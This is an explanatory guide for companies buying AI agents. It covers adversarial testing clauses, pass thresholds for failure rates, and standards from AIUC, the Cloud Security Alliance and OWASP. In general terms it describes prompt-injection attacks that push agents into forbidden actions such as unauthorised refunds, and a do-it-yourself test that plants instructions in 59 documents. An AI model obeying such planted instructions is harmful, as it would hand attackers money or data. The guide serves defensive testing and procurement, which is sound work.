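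*AI Red Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates the problem with the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks help a tester who is trying to break into the building, but they make a tester who is trying to talk their way past the staff look suspicious. The paper warns that the bank may end up with a false sense of security if the tools and methods don't match its priorities.

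The buyer's configuration matters as much as its choice of attacks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents, made this argument in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC says that assessing the underlying model can't establish whether a configured agent is under proper control. The agent's prompts, tools, permissions, data sources and approval points all affect what an attacker can achieve. AIUC discloses that it profits from outside assessments, but its argument is sound and also applies to tests that buyers run themselves.

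AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. A tester would try to make it perform forbidden actions, reach restricted data and take decisions outside its task. The report would then record the pass mark, the findings, the repairs, the result of a second test and the remaining risk. For the online retailer, this means testing the agent with the real refund limit and real access to orders, in a copy of the system where no money moves.

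Buyers can't test everything, so they need to record what wasn't tested. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends setting the minimum coverage before the test and reporting any untested category of threat as a finding. (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.) If the retailer tested refunds in English but nothing in German, its report should list attacks in German as untested, because managers might otherwise assume the overall pass covers them.

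### What should the contract include?

A buyer should get written permission to test its own installation by attacking it, because the seller's monitoring may otherwise flag the test as a real attack and suspend the account. The contract should also allow the buyer to publish its results. Some software licences forbid this, so the buyer should look for such a clause and ask the seller to remove it. A fair compromise gives the seller a few weeks before publication to check the findings and fix dangerous weaknesses, but does not let it block publication.

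VentureBeat suggests two conditions for the request for proposals, the document in which a company invites bids. The seller must have tested its product against an attacker who adapts to the target, and someone outside the seller must have tried to break it. An afternoon's work by one consultant would satisfy both conditions, so the buyer should also ask for the number of attempts and the results.

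Failure rates go out of date when the product changes, so the contract should require notice of changes that could affect them. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, different safety settings or guardrails, new tools or permissions, and a serious incident. It generally prefers retesting only the affected parts, if the institution can show that the rest hasn't changed. The buyer can reasonably ask for advance notice of planned updates, but should accept notice after an urgent repair, since waiting 30 days for the repair would leave it exposed to a known attack.

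The buyer makes some of these changes itself. If the retailer raises the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, the failure rate may stay the same, but each failure can cost ten times as much. If the retailer connects the assistant to a new database, attackers have new data to steal, which the old test didn't cover.

A pass threshold is easier to enforce on an agreed test than in live use, where a missed attack may leave no trace. The retailer could require that at most two of 1,258 attacks succeed against its own configuration, with the test repeated after each major update. If the product fails, the seller would have a fixed time to repair it, and after a second failure the retailer could end the contract without a penalty. The retailer should show the seller which attacks succeeded so that the seller can fix the cause, but use new attacks in the second test.

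Few buyers will get all of this. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small firm that subscribes online usually has to accept the standard ones. If a buyer can negotiate only one term, the right to test is probably the most valuable, because it lets the buyer check for unannounced changes.

### What do existing standards require?

Several organisations have written standards and questionnaires for buyers of AI products. These mostly cover whether a seller tests its safeguards, and leave the buyer to decide how many failures are too many.

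#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is AIUC's private standard for AI agents. The July 2026 release calls for third-party adversarial testing at least quarterly, but the requirement sets no maximum failure rate, so a certificate can't replace the counts. AIUC says only that a seller "may" periodically check an input filter's false positives and misses.

A seller could cite another part of AIUC-1 as a reason not to publish its failure rate. That part tells sellers to control the release of technical details that might help attackers, such as performance metrics. But it is concerned with public disclosure, so it's a poor reason to refuse a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

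Schellman, an auditing firm that assesses companies against the AIUC-1 standard, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that certification typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first helps the company find and close gaps in its policies and safeguards, then runs the attack tests, and an auditor checks the evidence. Closing the gaps first is good for security, but it means the certificate describes a system that its owner had just prepared for the test. This is one reason for a buyer to ask how the system did in later tests.

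In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. He compares this to companies paying the agencies that rate their debt, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This gives AIUC an incentive to test properly, but only if the policies cover the failures that matter to the buyer.

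Zeltser still considers the certificate useful evidence that someone tested the agent. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because the seller chooses what to certify. They should also ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC itself says certificates don't show whether a particular customer has configured the product safely.

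#### The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security standards, produces the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). Companies use this form to report how well they follow the Alliance's AI security controls, with room for reasons and evidence. It has 320 questions (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), one of which is whether the company reviews its audit policies every year. A seller can truthfully answer "yes" to a question like that whether its filter misses 0.2% of attacks or 20%.

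The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) marks the controls on analysing adversarial attacks and hardening a model against them as "Not Applicable" to customers. It justifies this for hardening on the grounds that customers neither train the model nor have access to it. That is correct, but a customer can still attack the finished product and measure how often it fails.

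The guidelines advise customers to check the provider's independent assessments for gaps that affect their own use, and to confirm that any fixes address their own risks. They also recommend service agreements with metrics for the model's performance and reliability. They don't suggest a failure rate as one of those metrics, but a buyer who wants one could add it.

#### OWASP's guides

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, which is for companies that want to hire a tester or buy testing software, comes closer to asking for failure rates. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the criteria tell buyers to demand transparent measures, such as the share of attacks that get past a guardrail and how often an agent uses its tools unsafely. Warning signs include scores that outsiders can't reproduce, claims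 of complete coverage, and standard collections of jailbreaks presented as original work. A good tester has people verify the most serious findings and keeps records that let others replay an attack.

The German testing firm usd criticises the guide in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026). It thinks the guide relies too heavily on automated tools and divides systems too crudely into simple and advanced, since even a simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. usd sells tests by human experts, so the first objection favours its own business. The second is convincing, because the retailer's email assistant looks simple but can pay out money.

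OWASP has written a verification standard for AI systems. Its chapter *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, available in Japanese translation, requires an automated check that measures how often a model produces harmful content and flags any increase beyond a set threshold. The requirement doesn't specify the threshold, but a buyer could copy it into a contract and fill in the number.

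### What can a small buyer do without a test team?

A small company can email the nine questions to a seller. It can also look for outside test results on its own surface. Gray Swan publishes free data on many models, and more results for filters may follow. *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), from the testing company SecureIQLab, describes a planned independent comparison that covers direct and indirect prompt injection, false positives, and how hard each product is to install and run. The comparison excludes standalone firewalls for agents, so its results will be less useful to a company whose main worry is what an agent does with its tools.

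The company can reduce the agent's permissions without any expertise in testing. It can set a low refund limit, give the agent read-only access where that is enough, and require a person's approval for anything irreversible.

Ordinary staff can also run a small test in a few days. They prepare 59 different documents of the kind the agent normally reads, and plant in each an instruction to do something harmless and easy to notice. If the agent ignores all 59 instructions, its failure rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 5%. A pass is weak evidence of safety, because skilled attackers would do better than the staff. A failure is much more informative, because a professional can almost certainly hijack an agent that an amateur can. The company can repeat the test with the same documents after every update.

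Several customers of the same product could share the cost of a professional test, much as financial companies use pooled audits to examine a common supplier. The shared test would cover the product in a typical configuration, and each company would still have to check its own permissions.
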